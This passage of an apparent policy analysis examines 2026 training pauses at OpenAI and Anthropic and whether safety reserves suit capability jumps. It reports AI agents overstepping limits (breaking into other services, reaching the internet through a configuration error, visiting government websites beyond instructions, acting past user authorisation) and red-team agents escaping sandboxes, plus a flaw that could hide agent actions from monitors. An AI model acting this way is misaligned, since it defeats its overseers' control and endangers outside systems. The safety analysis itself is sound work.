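The August pause had two triggers. One was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Because the two came together, we can't tell from this case whether a capability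 jump alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This applies the idea of staged release to training. By its own account in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It acknowledges that meeting its new security standards brought great cost and delay to its research.

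When OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra in September, its launch announcement said that selected organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The company also restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, which addresses a hazard it had already identified and measured. The short first stage could have exposed unknown hazards, but a few days of use by selected organisations would reveal only those that appeared often, so it would justify little reduction in the reserve.

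OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) instead links the pause to disclosures that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites. Both accounts describe incidents rather than a new jump in capability. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it gave no numerical threshold.

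OpenAI resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services let agents escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It also reported that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

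This is the best of the five cases for open-ended testing, because the search found hazards that a larger reserve would have left in place. But the search was incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. After this work, a planner would have had good reason to reduce the reserve, but not to zero.

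OpenAI also built a control that can halt its research models' output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November policy statement. Such a control can limit the harm from a hazard nobody has identified, if someone notices the harm in time.

Judging by its version number, GPT‑6.1 Astra was a small update, so a reserve tied to the capability jump would probably have been modest. OpenAI held the model back because it had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Internal tests had already measured this fault, so it was a known risk, and the tests were enough to stop the release without the reserve. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT‑6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

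Anthropic's delay comes closest to a precaution against a jump. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay did not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

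Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes could reduce missed risk if they also block attacks that nobody has thought of. But the number of issues doesn't show how much risk remains, and Anthropic has not said what reduction in risk would be enough to start training.

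Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer waits longer than its lead, a competitor may release a similar model first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The delay would then reduce the developer's own risk more than the world's. Coordinated delays would avoid this problem, but a larger reserve would not, because it can also hold back one developer while others continue.

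Exame reports that, according to OpenAI and Anthropic employees, some unreleased models may never reach the public. Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by customers, but Anthropic says this does not remove the risk. At OpenAI, a model in internal use can have access to the internet, staff messages and the company's code, so it needs a reserve even if it is never released to the public.
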